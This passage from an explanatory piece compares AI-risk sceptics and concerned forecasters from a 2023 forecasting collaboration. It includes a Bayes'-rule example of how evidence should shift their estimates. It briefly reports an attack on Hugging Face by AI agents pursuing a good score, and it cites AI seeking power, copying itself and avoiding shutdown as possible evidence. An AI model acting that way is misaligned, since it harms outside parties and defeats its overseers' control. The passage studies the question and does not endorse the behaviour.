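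The two sides would be swayed by different evidence about AI's consequences. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics said they would become more worried if AI sought power or helped create lethal technologies in practice. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, but would also be reassured if years passed and competent testers found no AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to the evidence the sceptics described than anything available in 2023, but the agents were trying to get a good score, and sceptics can fairly say that this isn't the same as seeking power.

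Reassuring results would narrow the gap between sceptical and concerned forecasters faster than alarming ones. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% and a concerned forecaster at 20% both see a result ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the sceptic should move to about 1.2% and the concerned forecaster to about 71%, which widens the gap in percentage points. After a result ten times more likely if catastrophe isn't coming, the concerned forecaster should fall to about 2.4%, leaving a gap of about 2.4 percentage points. It would take several independent alarming results, or one overwhelming one, to bring the sceptic up to the concerned forecaster's level.

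Most of the collaboration's short-term questions will have answers in 2030. If one group has clearly predicted the decade better, its forecasts for the 2030s will deserve more trust. The institute leaves open how much that record should count when judging forecasts for 2100, and the tournament's results so far give no reason to think it should count for much.
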